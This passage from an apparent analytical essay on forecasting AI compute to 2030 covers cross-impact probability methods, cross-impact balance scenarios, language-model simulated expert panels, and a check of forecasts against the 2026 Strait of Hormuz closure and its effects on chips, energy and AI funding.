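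Roponen and Salo use least squares to fit a joint distribution to the experts' judgments. Their method keeps the experts' initial probabilities fixed and minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the pair probabilities the distribution implies and those the experts' judgments imply. It also identifies the judgments that differ most from the fit, so that the experts can reconsider them.

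A least-squares fit to the three impossible judgments for 2030 would change 0.75 to 0.745, 0.65 to 0.644 and 0.15 to 0.155. Although these changes are small, the fitted distribution makes a slowdown certain when both of the other events happen and impossible when neither does. Few experts would accept either conclusion. The judgments were so inconsistent with one another that only an extreme distribution came close to all of them, so the experts would do better to revise them than to accept the fit.

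In Roponen and Salo's tests, workstations solving for every scenario at once ran out of memory when the number of scenarios reached tens of thousands. Their faster method adds one factor at a time and holds the earlier results fixed. Factors added early therefore have more influence on the result, so Roponen and Salo advise starting with the factors that the others don't affect.

Roponen and Salo tested the method in a study of how 3D printing might change the Finnish Defence Forces by 2035. Military and research experts chose eleven factors with three outcomes each, which makes 177,147 scenarios. The experts rated the links between outcomes from −3 to 3, skipping pairs that they thought gave no significant information about each other. Roponen and Salo converted the ratings into multipliers from one-third to three. A laptop calculated the probability of every scenario in 3.9 seconds.

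The result was a 41% chance that 3D printing would not play a major role in supplying spare parts in peacetime or in a crisis. Under the most likely conditions outside the armed forces, printed parts would probably matter in a crisis but not in peacetime. Roponen and Salo conclude that the armed forces would have to prepare deliberately, because the skills would not develop through everyday use.

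Some of the experts' answers were impossible. For example, they judged that stable growth in the industry would raise or leave unchanged the probability of all three outcomes for printing costs. One of these outcomes has to happen, so their probabilities must add up to 100%, and one can rise only if another falls. The rating scale makes such errors easy. A rating of 3 triples a probability, which is impossible for any outcome that starts above one-third, and several outcomes in the study started at 50% or more.

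Laurila (2023), in *Technology forecasting with a probabilistic cross-impact method*, applied the same procedure to civilian and military drones in Finland in 2040. In the model, drones that can carry more are more likely to serve mainly military purposes. Salo supervised the work and Roponen advised on it, so it is not an independent test. Nobody can check its forecasts until 2040.

### Asking in causal order

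Roponen and Salo also turn their results into a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow between any two factors that depend directly on each other and a table of conditional probabilities for each factor. A forecaster with only a few events can skip the fitting and fill in the tables directly, starting with the events that come first. These estimates cannot contradict one another because each applies to a different situation.

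For the 2030 example, suppose again that a funding cut has a 35% chance, and that a power shortage has a 15% chance after a funding cut and a 38% chance without one. The expert then gives the chance of a slowdown in each of four situations.

| Funding cut | Power shortage | Chance of this situation | Chance of a slowdown in it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5% | 85% | 4% |
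| Yes | No | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| No | Yes | 25% | 45% | 11% |
| No | No | 40% | 10% | 4% |

The contributions add up to 40%, matching the original estimate of a slowdown. The network also distinguishes between learning that there was no power shortage and preventing one, which experts tend to confuse. The chance of a slowdown falls to 35% if a forecaster learns that there was no shortage, and to 31% if governments prevent one. Learning that there was no shortage is less reassuring because a funding cut may have reduced the demand for power. A policymaker deciding whether to speed up grid connections needs the 31% estimate.

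Gordon expected cross-impact methods to be most useful when combined with other models. This is straightforward with the network, because each situation can have its own growth rates in the yearly equations. For example, if running compute were 0.5 billion H100-equivalents at the end of 2030, the formula linking the time horizon to compute would give a 50% horizon of about 870 hours, half of the 1,750 hours in the central forecast.

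### How many judgments the experts must make

For n events, Gordon's procedure needs n² − n judgments about pairs, which is 90 for ten events and 1,560 for forty. At two minutes per judgment, forty events would take an expert 52 hours, and Gordon warns that people are likely to fall asleep before they finish. Symmetric multipliers, which are the same in both directions, halve the counts to 45 and 780.

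Answers about every pair of events still leave most of the joint distribution undetermined. Ten events have 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes, so specifying their probabilities takes 1,023 numbers. Ten initial probabilities and 45 multipliers provide only 55. Asking about groups of three would add 120 questions for ten events and 9,880 for forty.

Experts giving conditional probabilities can't skip the pairs of events that seem unrelated. Panula-Ontto points out that leaving a probability unchanged is itself a judgment and may contradict the others. If a funding cut nearly always leads to cancelled chip orders, and cancelled orders nearly always lead to a slowdown, a funding cut and a slowdown can't be independent, even if the expert sees no direct link between them. He warns that as the list of events grows, experts may adjust numbers until they fit together and lose sight of what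 they believe. Godet advises using no more than six events.

In Panula-Ontto's program AXIOM, people therefore give only rough ratings of direct effects. In one of his examples, a rating of −1 cuts the probability of an outcome from 10.3% to 5.2%, and the program raises the probabilities of the alternatives so that the total remains 100%. This takes much less work, but the ratings are too rough to support exact probabilities. He suggests using the results to see which way an intervention would move the system.

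A Bayesian network also reduces the work if each event depends directly on only a few others. With at most two direct causes per event, ten events need no more than 35 probabilities and forty need no more than 155. The network needs fewer probabilities because it leaves out arrows between events, so the forecast can be wrong if one of those arrows should have been included. Without an arrow from funding to power, for example, a funding cut could not directly reduce the risk of a power shortage in the network.

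For the 2030 question, a short list of events is easy to justify because a few links matter much more than the rest. Six events would cover most of the large risks: a funding cut, a power shortage, a memory shortage that lasts beyond 2027, an interruption of chip supplies from Taiwan or South Korea, AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and a compute slowdown. Estimating how each event changes the probability of each of the others would take only 30 judgments, or an hour of an expert's time at two minutes each. However, Gordon concedes that nobody had proved conditional probabilities to be more accurate than direct estimates of the same events.

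## Building consistent scenarios without probabilities

When experts estimate how events change each other's probabilities, their estimates can contradict one another without anyone noticing. In 2001 Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed cross-impact balances, a method that doesn't use probabilities. Experts judge only how strongly each development helps or hinders the others, and a short calculation finds the combinations of developments that are consistent with those judgments.

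### The consistency test

Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, explains the steps. The analyst lists the factors and gives each a few possible states, such as cheap or scarce for funding. Experts score how each state influences every state of the other factors, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly favors). A scenario consists of one state for each factor. To test it, the analyst adds up the scores that each state receives from the other states in the scenario. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor,

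total score of the chosen state ≥ total score of any other state of that factor

Each factor must therefore be in the state that the others favor most, with ties allowed. Experts score only direct influences, because the calculation accounts for the indirect ones. The scores for one state's influence on the states of another factor normally add up to zero, since anything that favors cheap funding works against scarce funding. Only the differences between these scores matter, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change which scenarios are consistent.

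Weimer-Jehle's example is a group of five people who each agree with a statement, disagree or don't care. Only 2 of the 243 combinations of opinions are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray hold the same opinion, although neither influences the other directly.

### Three factors, eight combinations

The next table applies the method to AI in 2030. The scores are illustrative judgments based on the links described in earlier sections. Each row shows how one state influences the states in the columns.

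| | Power ample | Power tight | Funding cheap | Funding scarce | Progress fast | Progress slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power ample | – | – | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Power tight | – | – | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Funding cheap | −2 | +2 | – | – | +2 | −2 |
| Funding scarce | +2 | −2 | – | – | −2 | +2 |
| Progress fast | 0 | 0 | +3 | −3 | – | – |
| Progress slow | 0 | 0 | −3 | +3 | – | – |

Cheap funding makes power tight because companies can buy chips much faster than gas turbines. Tight power slows progress and worries investors a little, while funding and progress strengthen each other. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, likewise describes hardware, investment and algorithms as reinforcing one another. In the table, progress has no direct effect on power because it strains the grid mainly by drawing money into chips, and the funding rows already include that effect.

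Three factors with two states each give eight scenarios. The table below gives the total score of each chosen state. A negative total means the influences favor the other state, so the scenario is inconsistent.

| Power | Funding | Progress | Power total | Funding total | Progress total | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | Cheap | Fast | −2 | +4 | +3 | No |
| Ample | Cheap | Slow | −2 | −2 | −3 | No |
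| Ample | Scarce | Fast | +2 | −4 | −1 | No |
| Ample | Scarce | Slow | +2 | +2 | +1 | Yes |
| Tight | Cheap | Fast | +2 | +2 | +1 | Yes |
| Tight | Cheap | Slow | +2 | −4 | −1 | No |
| Tight | Scarce | Fast | −2 | −2 | −3 | No |
| Tight | Scarce | Slow | −2 | +4 | +3 | No |

The two consistent scenarios are a boom with too little power and a slump with power to spare. In the boom, cheap funding and fast progress reinforce each other strongly enough to outweigh the drag from tight power. In the slump, scarce funding and slow progress likewise outweigh the boost from spare power. Every scenario that pairs cheap funding with slow progress, or scarce funding with fast progress, is inconsistent.

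The first row is the single-trend baseline, in which money, electricity and AI progress all keep to their trends. Each trend looks reasonable alone, but the three don't fit together, because the money that sustains the boom also causes the power shortage.

The remaining scenarios can be turned into rough numbers. In the boom, power sets the limit, and the middle growth rate for power allows about 1 billion H100-equivalents at the end of 2030. In the slump, if companies hold spending at its 2026 level while chips keep getting cheaper, they would own about 0.4 billion. The formula linking compute to the time horizon gives 50% horizons of about 2,300 hours in the boom and 700 in the slump, compared with 7,200 in the baseline.

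### How much one score can matter

If the experts score power's influence on progress at 3 points instead of 1, no scenario is consistent. In the boom, tight power slows progress, which drives investors away. Chip purchases fall until there is enough power, and then progress recovers and investors return. Their money buys more chips, and power becomes tight again.

This is a boom-and-bust cycle, which could reasonably describe the AI industry, but an analyst who looks only for consistent scenarios would find none. Salo and colleagues call this possibility alarming and construct a three-factor table in which all 27 scenarios are inconsistent. Weimer-Jehle's succession procedure, which follows a scenario step by step, does find such cycles.

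### Paths and shocks

Succession starts from any scenario and moves each factor that fails the test to its most favored state. These moves may make other factors fail, so the analyst repeats the process until nothing changes or the sequence of scenarios starts to repeat. In the original table, starting from ample power, cheap funding and fast progress leads to the boom in one step.

The rule for changing factors affects where a starting point leads. If all failing factors change at once, four of the eight starting points lead to endless alternation between two inconsistent scenarios. If only the factor with the largest shortfall changes at each step, four starting points lead to the boom and four to the slump. Weimer-Jehle proves that the consistent scenarios themselves are the same under either rule.

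Succession steps have no dates. Vögele, Poganietz and Mayer, in *How to deal with non-linear pathways towards energy futures*, use the method to find the consistent scenarios for each period and link them into a tree. This lets them map trends that change direction, which the energy scenarios used in policy advice often miss because they extend trends in a straight line. In the AI example, a table for 2035 would need different scores, because turbines ordered in 2026 would be running by then. Suppose that in the 2035 table cheap funding favors ample power by 2 points and scarce funding no longer affects power. The boom of 2030 then leads to ample power, cheap funding and fast progress, a combination that was inconsistent in the 2030 table. The slump can lead to either ample or tight power, so the tree branches there.

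A temporary shock can also change the path permanently. In the boom, the total for fast progress is +1 and the total for slow progress is −1. Suppose a disappointing generation of models lowers the total for fast progress by 3 points, to −2, for one step. Progress becomes slow, funding dries up, and power becomes ample as chip purchases fall. The industry stays in the slump after the shock has passed, whereas a trend line with a temporary dip would show a recovery.

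Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, separates several kinds of disturbance in a model of Germany's energy transition that has 15 factors with three states each. Some runs include one unusually strong shock in 2030. Others use a different score table throughout, to represent a different world. In a third group, the scores are uncertain, and the program draws new ones in each period. The rest have only ordinary random shocks, for comparison. Each setup has 500 runs.

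When the scores were uncertain, 2.8% of runs ended with high emissions, which almost never happened in the other groups. The result depends on the assumption that uncertainty about the scores doubles by the second period, triples by the third and keeps growing. Ross says these shares are not probabilities and warns against treating the paths as validated forecasts of how an economy adjusts.

### Models that include AI

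Researchers have used cross-impact balances for energy, innovation and climate policy, but apparently not yet for AI progress itself. The closest study, *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025), models the whole world in 2040 using 11 factors, including conflict, energy, the economy and information technology. The information technology factor has three states (limited, managed or unmanaged rollout), which don't distinguish AI from other technology.

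The team made more than 1,800 judgments and found 11 consistent scenarios among 4.05 million. Nine describe a world of poverty, authoritarian government and violence, one social collapse, and one an enormous improvement in human wellbeing. Information technology spreads without management in the four declining worlds reached from the most starting points, while its rollout is limited in the collapse.

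Homer-Dixon and colleagues call the consistent scenarios the world's most probable futures, but their method can't show this. About ten thousand starting points, or 0.25% of the total, lead to the good future. That share isn't the good future's probability, because it counts all starting points equally, however little they resemble the present world. The share also depends on the rule for making changes.

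The team's scores measure how confident it was in each influence, whereas Weimer-Jehle's measure how strong each influence is. A weak influence that everyone is sure of can therefore outweigh a strong but disputed one. The team expects errors in the scores to be mostly unbiased and to cancel out, but they may well be biased in the same direction because the same people made all the judgments.

Most published AI scenarios have no score table. *What can Europe's AI-future look like?*, by Beckert and Cuhls, discusses five that experts developed for the European Commission. In one, "The Global AI Winter", businesses cannot rely on AI because it keeps making things up, the investment bubble bursts, and funding goes elsewhere. This closely matches the slump in the example. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK government, is meant for testing policies, and its scenarios are explicitly not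 predictions. A score table would let readers see which links each scenario depends on and what would happen if one of those links were weaker.

### Language models as the expert panel

A table of fifteen factors with three states each needs 1,890 scores, which would take an expert 63 hours at two minutes per score. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to do the scoring. The runs with shocks also use their table.

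The model played five experts, on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. It was instructed to argue and not to agree too quickly. The simulated panel chose the factors, then settled on a score and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 for each influence. A program simulated the years from 2025 to 2050 in 10,000 runs, varying the scores more where confidence was low. Ten simulated stakeholders then picked one path, and three simulated modelers turned it into figures such as a carbon price. Anyone can check the stated reason for a score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words.

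Ross and Ross did not compare the scores with those of human experts. Five characters played by one model share the same training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people. The confidence ratings determine how widely the runs spread, but they are also untested.

The evidence is better for numerical estimates. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had AI models simulate panels of five experts to predict how often AI agents succeed on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. The two strongest models' predictions correlated with the real success rates at 0.91 to 0.98, with an average error of about 5 percentage points. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the tests, the correlation turned negative on two of the three sets. The models were therefore relying heavily on what they knew about particular systems, which would help less with systems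 that don't exist yet.

Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat three human-panel studies, two on cybersecurity and one on melting ice sheets. The simulated and human panels agreed on most quantities. They differed most on long-range forecasts and open-ended counts, and filling in a score table for AI in 2030 requires similarly long-range judgments.

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated cybersecurity risks lower on average than human experts did. Underrating only the harmful influences in a cross-impact table could change which scenarios count as consistent. A bias that shifted the scores for all states of a factor equally would have no effect, because only the differences between those scores matter.

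Some researchers leave the judgments to people. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which used a related method, a language model supplied arguments about which conditions could coexist, and people made the ratings. *Key learnings from an AI based approach for scenario narratives* uses AI to write the stories for five consistent scenarios of Europe in 2050. A direct test of simulated panels would be to have people score the same factors, then compare their surviving scenarios with those from the simulated panels. Comparing individual scores would not be enough, because changing one influence score by 2 points in the AI example eliminates every surviving scenario.

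### Consistent is not the same as likely

Planners were arguing about probabilities in scenarios long before Weimer-Jehle's method. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) traces the opposition to Herman Kahn, who wrote scenarios of nuclear war at RAND in the 1950s, and to Pierre Wack, who brought scenarios to the oil company Shell. Wack thought probabilities made scenarios look like forecasts, when their purpose was to get managers thinking about several futures. His successors added a practical objection: teams can agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on how probable they are.

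Weimer-Jehle avoids probabilities because experts' understanding of political and economic systems is often qualitative, so a precise probability can imply more knowledge than they have. Experts plausibly rank influences more reliably than they estimate probabilities, and their contradictory answers about conditional probabilities are some evidence for this. But the argument rests on reasoning and experience, and settling it would require comparing both kinds of judgment with actual outcomes.

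Salo and colleagues object that the consistency test discards too many scenarios. In one of Weimer-Jehle's own examples, only 3 of 324 scenarios pass. An analyst who studies only those three may underestimate the total risk, because the rejected scenarios can still happen. This matters most for safety decisions, where regulators want estimates that err on the high side.

The AI example has the same problem. The scenario with scarce funding, tight power and slow progress fails the consistency test because scarce funding eases the power shortage. The probability network in the previous section includes the same influence but still gives a 5% chance of a funding cut and a power shortage happening together, a risk that the consistency test leaves out.

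An analyst can keep scenarios that fail narrowly, since the scores show how far each one falls short. Salo and colleagues accept that deliberately adding dangerous scenarios can help, but they argue that without probabilities nobody can tell whether the analyst has added enough. Their method allows ranges, so experts don't have to give exact probabilities. Panula-Ontto, in *Probabilistic Logics in Foresight*, goes further and argues that probability suits vague expert knowledge because it can express uncertainty.

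Millett adds that people don't treat scenarios equally even when told to. In more than 100 projects, he found that executives were drawn to the scenarios that interested them, often because of wishful thinking. Probabilities made them consider likely futures they disliked. He helped develop software that calculates scenario probabilities, so he is not a neutral judge, but he recommends it only for teams with the time and willingness to use it.

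The disagreement continues in work on AI. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* argues that scenarios meant as forecasts should follow the rules of probability as well as cause and effect. *Polyscene* (2026) describes a newer scenario-planning tool that assesses plausibility without assigning probabilities.

For the 2030 question, a forecaster can start with the consistency test because it is quick and shows which influences decide the outcome. In the example, these are the effects of funding on power and of power on progress. The forecaster can then ask experts for the probabilities of all eight scenarios, including the six that failed the test.

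## A test case from 2026: the closure of the Strait of Hormuz

Most of the forecasts described so far are for 2030 or later and can't be checked yet, but the war in Iran allows an earlier check. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and most shipping soon stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. About a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas (LNG, gas cooled to a liquid for shipping) had passed through the strait. The closure threatened chip production, electricity supply and funding for AI at the same time. Several analysts traced these links within months, so we can now compare their conclusions with a plain extension of the compute trend.

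### Nine months of partial closure

The closure was never complete, and it eased and tightened several times. The United States and Iran agreed on a two-week ceasefire in April and on a framework for reopening the strait in mid-June. Shipping companies thought confidence could take weeks to rebuild (Okasaka, Lerh and colleagues, *Shippers remain cautious on Hormuz strait transit*, 2026), but Saudi, Qatari and Emirati cargoes were moving again within days (World Oil, *Hormuz reopening gains momentum as tankers resume transit*, 2026). By July 13 the conflict was escalating and Iran claimed that passage was impossible (Gnana, *Oil jumps amid fears of prolonged disruption in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). On August 24 ship trackers saw only two tankers cross (MarineLink, *Strait of Hormuz Commodity Vessel Transits at Three-Month Low*, 2026). But many tankers crossed with their position-broadcasting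 transponders switched off, and Gulf producers were still exporting oil this way in September (Tan, *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*, 2026).

In early December the strait is partly open but still dangerous. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reports that US forces are blockading Iranian oil exports and that Iran is still attacking ships. Commercial vessels suffered 33 strikes in November. Gulf oil exports have fallen much less than visible traffic. They stayed above 80% of their pre-war level in November, according to Reuters' *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount* (2026), and Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026) describes Gulf shipping as largely recovered.

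The recovery in oil is a poor guide to the effect on AI, because power stations burn far more gas than oil. In October the world's largest LNG buyer expected the disruption to Qatar's exports to last into the winter (Bloomberg, *World’s top LNG buyer sees Qatar supply disruption persisting into winter*, 2026). The attacks also damaged LNG plants, and the IEA expects this damage to affect supply in the medium term (*Gas Market Report, Q3-2026*, 2026).

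### What forecasters expected

On April 10, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) rated how much a long closure would threaten each part of the AI supply chain. The risk was low for Asian chip factories and US data centers, medium for data centers in Europe and the rest of Asia, medium to high for data centers in the Gulf, and high for Gulf investment. The newsletter concluded that a long closure probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute.

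Chip factories get the low rating because they spend little on energy relative to their revenue. TSMC used 25 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's total, but paid about $3 billion for it, less than 3% of its revenue. It kept more than half of its revenue as operating profit. If electricity prices rose tenfold, the bill would be nearly 30% of revenue, and TSMC would still make a profit without raising its own prices.

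A similar argument applies to helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers. The Gulf supplied about a third of the world's helium, and chip makers use about 24% of the world's supply. The remaining two-thirds is nearly three times what they need, so they can keep producing if they outbid other users. Epoch AI was less sure about helium because its analyst knew little about that market.

Gulf investors looked more vulnerable because their money comes largely from oil and gas. They had reportedly committed $300 billion to AI in total. But they invest tens of billions a year, while worldwide spending on AI may soon exceed a trillion. If Gulf investors had been providing $50 billion a year and stopped, the loss would equal about 7% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026. At the baseline growth rate, new compute grows by about 7% in under a month.

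The Asia Group's *AI & Data Centers* (2026), last updated on June 29, also called the alarm over helium overstated in the near term, although South Korea had bought 55% of its helium from the Gulf and Taiwan 69%. The consulting firm worried more about rising costs across the industry. Aluminum cost 20% to 30% more than a year earlier. The price of sulfuric acid, which is used to refine copper, was rising because some of the sulfur used to make it comes through the strait. Central banks facing higher inflation might raise interest rates, and the largest technology companies were already on course to spend about 90% of their operating cash flow on data centers and equipment. The Asia Group argued that even a modest rise in borrowing costs could make investors reconsider hundreds of billions of dollars of projects not yet under construction.

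In *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Joseph Farsakh concentrates on politics. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had committed roughly $2.5 trillion to US-linked technology and were planning 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI capacity. Iranian drones then hit three Amazon data centers in the region. Farsakh argues that Gulf investment slows or goes elsewhere when governments begin to doubt their partnership with the United States, but he also thinks their move toward independence is unlikely to redirect their technology investment. His forecast is hard to score because it allows for both outcomes.

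### Chip makers outbid other buyers

Chip makers did well despite the closure. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter was 50.9% higher than a year earlier, and its operating margin was 58.7%, according to 黃 (2026) in *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成*. The company now plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion this year, up from at most $56 billion in its earlier plan. It had record monthly revenue in October, partly because of new iPhones. TSMC has also raised its full-year forecast, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025* (2026).

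South Korea exported a record $63 billion of chips in November, 265% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026). The number of chips grew by less than that, because the memory shortage has raised prices. 박 (2026), in *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*, reports that the contract price of a standard memory chip rose from $45 in July to $51 in November. Neither country's figures cover AI chips alone, but they would be much lower if the closure had stopped production.

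According to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Asian Imports of LNG to Increase Despite Rising Costs* (2026), the spot price of LNG in northern Asia rose from $10.40 per million British thermal units before the war to $29.30 in mid-October. If all the electricity TSMC used in 2024 had come from 50% efficient power stations burning gas bought at that price, the increase would have added about $3.2 billion a year to its costs, less than 2% of its revenue at the third-quarter pace. The gas would have been about 1% of Asia's LNG imports.

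Other LNG buyers absorbed the shortage by competing for cargoes and buying less. In June, higher Asian prices and record Egyptian purchases drew US cargoes away from Europe, which took less than half of US exports for the first time in nearly two years, according to Reuters' *US LNG exports to Europe decline as Asia prices surge* (2026). Bloomberg's *US LNG Flowing to Europe as Premium Over Asia at Four-Year High* (2026) reports that by the end of November, Europe was paying its largest premium over Asia in four years and drawing cargoes back. High prices also reduced China's purchases. The consultancy Rystad Energy expects importers to spend $39 billion more on LNG in 2026 while buying less, according to LNG Industry's *Rystad Energy* (2026). That extra $39 billion is about 5% of what the four large technology companies plan to spend this year.

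### Gulf money and interest rates

Forecasters were right that some Gulf projects would slow down. In late May, The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom* reported that Pure Data Center Group had paused investment decisions in the Middle East and that other decisions were taking longer. The Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN said the war hadn't changed their ambitions, though both had an incentive to sound confident. A $20 billion data center partnership between Brookfield Asset Management and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund was still going ahead, according to CSIS.

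The expected fall in oil revenue was probably temporary. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose from about $72 a barrel before the war to $95.50 on December 2. At that price, the Gulf states together would earn about as much from oil as before, even with exports at 80% of their old volume. They had lost far more export volume in the spring, and the recovery was uneven because Qatar depends heavily on gas. Investors also remained willing to fund the leading laboratories. Anthropic's share sale, one of the deals that Epoch AI thought a loss of Gulf money could affect, raised about $79 billion in November.

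Interest rates rose, as The Asia Group had feared. The yield on ten-year US government bonds went from nearly 4.5% in June to 5.02% on December 4, though the war's share of that rise is unknown. An increase of half a percentage point adds only about 1.5% to the yearly cost of the one-gigawatt data center in the earlier example. The strain on cash was greater than The Asia Group expected, because the five largest companies spent about 103% of their operating cash flow in the first nine months of 2026. Investors became more cautious during the autumn fall in AI shares, but government deficits, weak revenue at OpenAI and the companies' own borrowing could all have contributed.

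### Comparing the forecasts with the compute trend

The next table gives estimates of the world's compute at the end of 2026, starting from the stock of 21.3 million H100-equivalents a year earlier. The first two rows extend the growth in yearly additions. The third is the second row with chip output assumed to fall by 60% from March, roughly in proportion to the Gulf's share of Taiwanese and South Korean helium. The last applies the growth that Epoch AI measured over the year to November.

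| Method | Compute at the end of 2026 (millions of H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| January growth rate, 3.3 times a year | 68 |
| Growth rate of 2025, 2.7 times a year | 60 |
| Growth rate of 2025, with helium as a bottleneck | 40 |
| Measured growth to November | 55 |

The two trend forecasts were 9% and 24% too high, and the helium forecast was 27% too low. Epoch AI didn't give a number for total compute in its April analysis, but it expected growth to continue, which is effectively the same as extrapolating the trend. Tracing the links therefore predicted the total no better than extrapolation did. It did give forecasters a reason not to cut their forecasts, which they wouldn't have had from the helium figures alone.

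Most of the excess in the first row comes from the ChatGPT surge, which the January rate includes. The remaining gap of about 5 million could come from the war, the memory shortage that began before it, or errors in the estimates.

### Weak links and slow links

Several links turned out to be weak because buyers could pay more or switch suppliers. Others take years to have their full effect, so their small effect in 2026 doesn't show that they are weak.

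| Link | Weak or slow | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gas and helium to chip factories | Weak | High profits let factories outbid other buyers, and the US also supplies both |
| Gulf sites to total data center capacity | Mostly weak | Companies can build elsewhere, if they can get power there |
| Gulf oil revenue to AI funding | Probably weak | Oil exports recovered, and most of the money comes from other sources |
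| Electricity prices to new data centers in Europe and Asia | Slow | Expensive power discourages new projects much more than it shuts existing ones |
| Energy prices to interest rates and funding | Slow | Inflation affects rates over months, and companies have already contracted much of their spending |
| Damaged LNG plants to gas supply | Slow | Repairs and new plants take time |

If developers moved 8 to 10 gigawatts of planned Gulf capacity to the United States, they would face the bottlenecks described earlier, including queues for turbines and grid connections. Epoch AI notes that having fewer suitable places to build would probably reduce total capacity somewhat. But the planned Gulf capacity is only about 4% of the 210 gigawatts in the middle row of the power table for 2030.

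Expensive electricity may already have delayed one European project, OpenAI's Stargate UK data center. The Next Web reports that OpenAI paused it over industrial electricity costs more than four times those in the United States. The war alone cannot explain such a large gap, so the pause is weak evidence about the closure's effects.

### One case without a control

The estimate of 60 million is a guess at what compute would have been without the war. Demand for AI might have grown even faster in that case, which would mean the closure did more harm than the table suggests. The baseline growth rate of 2.5 doesn't describe a year without war either, because Epoch AI fitted it partly to sales made after the fighting began.

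The case is strong evidence against the claim that losing much of the Gulf's gas and helium would stop advanced chip production within nine months. It is weaker evidence about a complete closure, because Epoch AI's ratings assumed that the strait would stay closed for many more months, but some cargoes got through, particularly after the June agreement. A wider war that cut off other suppliers could have a very different result.

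The case is also weak evidence about whether tracing links is the better method. Most shocks don't break a strong trend within a year, so a forecaster who always expects the trend to continue will usually be right. The prediction that Gulf projects would suffer more than Asian chip factories is a better test, because a trend in total compute doesn't show differences between regions. Early evidence supports that prediction, but it wasn't difficult to make, since Iran was attacking data centers in the Gulf.

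Comparing regions is the closest substitute for a control. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, while mainland China gets about 3%. If expensive gas slows data center construction, growth in the first three should fall further below its earlier rate than growth in mainland China. Export controls also limit China's growth, so a forecaster would need to allow for those and perhaps also compare Europe with the United States. Large data centers can take about two years to build, so a cancellation in 2026 may not reduce capacity until 2028.

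## Whether including interactions improves forecasts

The Hormuz closure is one case, and a forecaster who traces links can be right once by luck. Testing whether including interactions generally improves forecasts requires comparing many forecasts that include them with many that don't. No one appears to have published such a comparison between cross-impact methods and trend extrapolation for AI. The available evidence comes from other fields, from experiments with conditional questions, and from AI forecasts whose dates have passed.

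### What a fair test needs

Both methods have to answer the same questions, and the forecasters have to fix their answers before anyone knows the outcomes. One of the methods should be a simple baseline. For events that either happen or don't, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they really believe.

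In the earlier example, chip production and power supply each have a 60% chance of keeping to their trends. A forecaster who treats them as independent gives a 36% chance that both do, and one who includes the link gives 54%. If both keep to their trends, the first forecaster scores 0.41 and the second 0.21. Otherwise, the first scores 0.13 and the second 0.29. So even if 54% is exactly right, the forecaster who includes the link gets the worse score on 46% of such questions.

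The average advantage of including the link is 0.54 × 0.198 − 0.46 × 0.162, or about 0.03 per question. The advantage varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.18, so it takes about 120 independent questions for the average to reach twice its standard error. Forecasters of AI don't have 120 independent questions, because the same investors, chip makers and power companies affect most of the outcomes.

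For quantities such as compute, a forecaster can compare errors on a logarithmic scale. The baseline forecast is 146 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, and the version with a power limit gives 117 million. The baseline's 80% band one year ahead extends a factor of 1.4 either way, which includes 117 million, so next year's figure probably won't show which forecast is more accurate. The forecasts are also of slightly different quantities, since one counts chips sold and the other counts chips running.

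### One firm's engineering projects

The closest thing to a direct test is *Validating Cross-Impact Analysis in Project Risk Management* (Bañuls, López-Vargas and colleagues, 2016), which built a cross-impact model of an industrial engineering company's consulting projects. The model has 13 events. Four are facts known before a project starts, such as whether the team has the right experience. Five concern the work itself, such as whether the client cooperates. The other four are results: on-time delivery, a satisfied customer, a profit and a better reputation. Two executives used the firm's records and their own experience to give each event a starting probability, and they judged how the events affected one another.

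The team then entered facts about projects the firm carried out the following year. Given the four starting facts, the model got 6.35% of the other events wrong. With the five facts about the work added, it got 3.57% wrong, but that figure covers only the four results. The first run got 5.95% of those results wrong, so the extra facts reduced the errors from five to three out of 84. Bañuls and colleagues say they tested 22 projects, but their percentages fit 21.

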